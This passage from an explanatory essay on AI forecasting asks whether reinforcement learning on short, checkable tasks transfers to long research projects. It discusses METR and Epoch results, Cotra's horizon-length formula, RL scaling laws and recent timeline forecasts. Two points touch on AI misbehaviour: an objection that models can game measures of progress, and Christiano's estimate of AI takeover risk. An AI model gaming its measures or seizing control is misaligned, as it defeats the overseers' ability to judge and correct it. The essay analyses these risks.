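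The new argument depends on AI research being checkable. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in finding a measure of progress that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist:

- how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- how quickly a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity

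He also argues that a better learning method tends to help everywhere. Reasoning models, for example, started with school mathematics and simple programming problems and are now useful in many other fields.

Patel's reply is fairly convincing for the video-game measure, because that measure rewards the ability to learn rather than any one skill. A developer could generate thousands of unfamiliar games and train a model to master each one quickly, all inside the data centre. Whether that ability would help with the biologist's slides is unknown. In a game, the model can see from the score when it has made a mistake, while the biologist may explain a mistake once, in words, and expect the model not to repeat it. The OpenAI and METR results also suggest that models are still weak at choosing what to investigate and at designing tests, which are the parts of AI research that the researcher still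 does under these measures.

Christiano is more confident that such training would be enough. In the introduction to their November interview, Patel summarises Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. Christiano also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. If he's right, a model could learn what it needed during its first month-long project, so training wouldn't have to include one. There would also be much less need to build an environment for every skill. This is a prediction about future systems, and the 2026 measurements don't test it.

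### How much is due to reinforcement learning

None of these series measures how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning. METR and OpenAI test finished systems, which differ from their predecessors in many ways. Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement came from the software around the model, such as tools that run and check its code, rather than the model itself.

Pre-training also improved over the same period. Patel describes a study that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs. A stronger base model would lengthen the time horizon even if reinforcement learning stayed the same.

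According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. AI assistants could have helped staff improve the pre-training data, the training environments or the tools, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. METR also warned that its measure covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

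The most suggestive evidence comes from comparing fields. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This is what you would expect if reinforcement learning had caused the acceleration and the gains had not spread far. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could have missed a change there.

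As with the mathematical proofs, researchers would need to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. To test transfer, they could limit training to tasks of up to, say, one hour, and then test the model on tasks that take a person a day or a week, including some that only people can grade. The week-long tasks would be about 40 times as long as any in training. The experiment with chained school problems tested transfer in this way on a tiny scale and found some transfer to longer chains.

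## What the dispute means for AI forecasts

If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, developers may already have most of what they need to train AI that outperforms people at long projects. If not, the training examples may have to be as long as the projects, and training could take millions of times as much computation. Forecasters who disagree about this can differ by decades on when such AI will arrive.

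### Horizon length in Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, made this uncertainty part of a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her formula is

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

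$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the work it would do in one second at human speed. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training samples, which grows with the number of parameters $P$. $H$ is the *effective horizon length*, or how many subjective seconds each sample lasts. Epoch AI explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. (It is not the $1/(1-\gamma)$ that reinforcement-learning researchers call the effective horizon.)

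Cotra gives the example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. If the model has 3 billion parameters, it needs about 65 billion samples under her values of $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. If each sample is an hour of play and the model performs $10^{11}$ operations per subjective second, training takes about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or $200 million at the price of computation she assumed for 2020. If each sample lasts one second instead, the cost falls by a factor of 3,600, to about $60,000.

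She expected a transformative model to be far larger, with about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, and considered three ranges of horizon length:

| Case | Median horizon | Median training compute (operations) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long | 1 year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |

Even the short case needs about 150 million times as much computing as OpenAI Five's training. She gave most of the remaining weight to estimates based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, her overall forecast gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050, with a median of 2052.

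The gap in years between the three cases depends on how fast computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the source of the table's weights, lists Cotra's best guesses that computing doubles every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2 to 3.5 years. If the first figure means computing per dollar, the two trends together double the effective computing a dollar buys every 1.1 to 1.5 years. At constant spending, the roughly 3,000-fold gap between the short and medium cases would take 13 to 17 years to close, and the gap between the medium and long cases would take about as long. Rising spending would bring the dates closer together.

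Other assumptions matter as much as the horizon. The best guess in *Disagreement with bio anchors* gives the three cases almost the same relative weights as Cotra's, at 24%, 35% and 17%, but its median is 2036, 16 years earlier. This is mainly because it assumes faster algorithmic progress and a smaller model, and puts less weight on evolution and the genome. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated how fast effective computing would grow. With faster growth, the same disagreement about horizon length separates forecasts by fewer years. According to Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, even the long-horizon case would probably become affordable this century if Cotra's trends continued.

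### Why Cotra was unsure about the horizon

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her main argument for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably selected for this ability over generations that lasted months or years. Comparing two similar models to see which learns better might take just as long.

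She also gave several reasons why a shorter horizon might be enough. People can reward actions that they expect to help later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can use expert iteration, which combines many short reasoning steps into a better decision and trains the model to reproduce it. Once a model has learned some skills, it may also be able to apply them to tasks of any length, as with the rules of addition.

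A model will probably need a mixture of short and long samples, and their average length is very sensitive to the proportions. Suppose 80% of the samples last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. The average sample then lasts 15 minutes. If the proportion at each stage is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years, which takes about 150,000 times as much computing.

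### Does ten times the horizon need ten times the data?

In Cotra's formula, computing is proportional to the horizon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested this with a simple task, in which a neural network labels handwritten digits and is rewarded immediately for each correct label. The experiment made the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier labels as well, and varied the horizon $h$ from 1 to 256 steps. Since the earlier labels had nothing to do with the reward, a longer horizon only added noise.

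The number of labels needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a straight line,

$$N \approx a + bh.$$

The term $a$ reflects the difficulty of recognising digits, and $bh$ is the extra data needed because of misplaced credit. Suppose $a$ is 10,000 and $b$ is 100. Increasing the horizon from 1 to 100 steps only doubles the data, from about 10,000 labels to 20,000, but going from 100 to 10,000 steps multiplies it by about 50. Cotra's formula is therefore roughly right for long horizons and too pessimistic for short ones. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether $a$ is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

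They also found that the horizon mostly multiplies the computing needed for training by a constant factor and doesn't change how fast it grows with model size. This is mildly good news for developers, because a long horizon makes large models expensive to train but no less worthwhile to scale up.

However, the experiment lengthened the period over which the algorithm assigned credit, not the task itself. Each digit was independent of the previous label, so the network never had to explore or recover from a mistake. Fu and colleagues proved that when a model must get every step right before it receives any reward, the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially with the task's length. The straight line is therefore optimistic for month-long projects unless developers can provide a curriculum or feedback along the way. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the result to support one such approach,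 which adjusts the number of steps an agent can take to match its competence.

### How pre-training changes the calculation

Hilton and colleagues estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match the level that their scaling law predicts for a very large network after 5 billion steps. By their estimate, the network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as the person. The researchers trained all their networks from scratch and expected pre-training to narrow this gap.

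Cotra had also considered the possibility that short-horizon prediction would do nearly all the work, so that a model would need little further training to learn long tasks. Language models have partly followed this pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than 4% as much computing as its pre-training, so it would be wrong to multiply the whole training budget by the length of an episode. A better approximation for a language model is

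$$\text{training compute} \propto T + nL,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in pre-training, $n$ is the number of reinforcement-learning attempts and $L$ is the number of tokens per attempt. This treats all tokens as equally expensive. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then runs 5.7 million attempts, the number in the earlier cost estimate. If each attempt takes a million tokens, reinforcement learning adds 57% to the total. If each takes 100 million, it uses 57 times as many tokens as pre-training.

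So pre-training makes the horizon irrelevant for short episodes but not for very long ones. Pre-training helps most if a model can learn to do long projects from a few examples. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, people can do this better than AI because evolution trained our ancestors on long-term goals for hundreds of millions of years and because we learn from fewer examples. Text may give a language model some of the head start that evolution gave people, but it mostly records the results of long projects and leaves out many of the decisions made along the way.

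### Companies that want to learn from experience

Some researchers are trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with much less human data. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up committed to reinforcement learning as its route to superintelligence. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

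Silver's bet depends on the premise in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that an agent's own experience can replace human data as the main source of new knowledge. The evidence from Go supports this premise, but AlphaStar is a less encouraging precedent because it relied on recordings of human games. If Ineffable's agents succeeded only in worlds with exact rules and scores, or needed a language model trained on human text to get started, that would count against the premise.

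Richard Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding. They call this the "big world hypothesis". If they're right, training environments built in advance can never be enough, which would be a problem for Ineffable too if it trains mainly in simulations.

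Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but he considers this "totally curable" with a training method he and Javed are developing. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Oak Lab's approach would avoid the need to predict every situation in advance. But an agent that learns from the real world can't play millions of games in three days, so it would have to learn much more from each experience than current systems do. If a language model with fixed parameters could learn an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a new employee does, using only its notes and context, that would be strong evidence that continual learning isn't necessary. Oak Lab's plan would also look less promising if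 its agents still forgot old skills at large scale.

### Forecasts that depend on automating AI research

The largest AI companies add reinforcement learning to language models and hope the resulting systems will solve the remaining problems themselves. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI envisaged hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" by late 2026 and a fully automated research workforce by early 2028. That timeline depends on models transferring skills from checkable tasks lasting hours to research projects lasting months.

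In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates much closer. *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes their predictions, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown:

- They think a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put his median at about 2030.
- They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

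The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had put the chance of the acceleration seen in benchmarks and other measures at only about 4%. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default.

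These forecasts no longer use horizon length as an input, but the same question applies to "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas. It takes a long time to find out whether a research direction was good, so research taste may be hard to train with short episodes. OpenAI's staff still considered themselves better than their agents at choosing what to research. A good test for 2027 would be whether researchers continue to override the agents' choices, and whether the overridden choices would have worked. If people were still clearly better at the end of the year, or METR found that Anthropic's pace had fallen back, the forecast would look much too early.

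In his November interview with Patel, Christiano gave superintelligence roughly a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. His view depends partly on the idea that training inside a data centre can produce abilities that work outside it.

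If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that alone will be only weak evidence that Christiano was wrong. He gave that outcome a two-in-three chance, while a sceptic who put the chance of superintelligence at 2% would have given it 98%, so it would favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1. A more informative test would be whether models trained mainly in data centres keep failing at unfamiliar jobs in real workplaces even as they improve on tests.

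### Reasons to expect slower progress

Ord expects progress to slow because further gains from reinforcement learning have become expensive. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't refute this, because a company can speed up by spending more or by using AI in its research. Published results from a leading developer would weaken Ord's argument more if they showed that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning now gives the improvement that took a hundredfold increase in 2024.

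Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world for language models to reach human-level intelligence. He also thinks reinforcement learning needs too many trials to supply the missing information, and that AI should learn mainly by predicting what will happen in the world, using data such as video. AI systems' success at mathematical proofs is weak evidence against his view, since proofs require little knowledge of the physical world. Stronger evidence would be a language-model system that learned unfamiliar physical work, such as repairs in a stranger's house, from only a little extra training on video or robot data.

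In the September discussion, Patel asked which technical problem would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Schulman answered that models' weak judgement and self-checking may keep holding research back. He said a model may write far more code than a person, but this doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. O'Neill was concerned that today's combination of language models and reinforcement learning may be far from the best possible way to learn.

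The arithmetic behind Schulman's point is that research would go twice as fast if AI made half of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, and ten times as fast if it did this for 90% of the work. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is therefore consistent both with an acceleration that has just begun and with one already running into bottlenecks. Schulman's explanation would be wrong if Anthropic's pace reached ten times its old rate while its staff did the same share of the work as now. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate despite much better models, the AI Futures forecasters would have a hard time explaining why.
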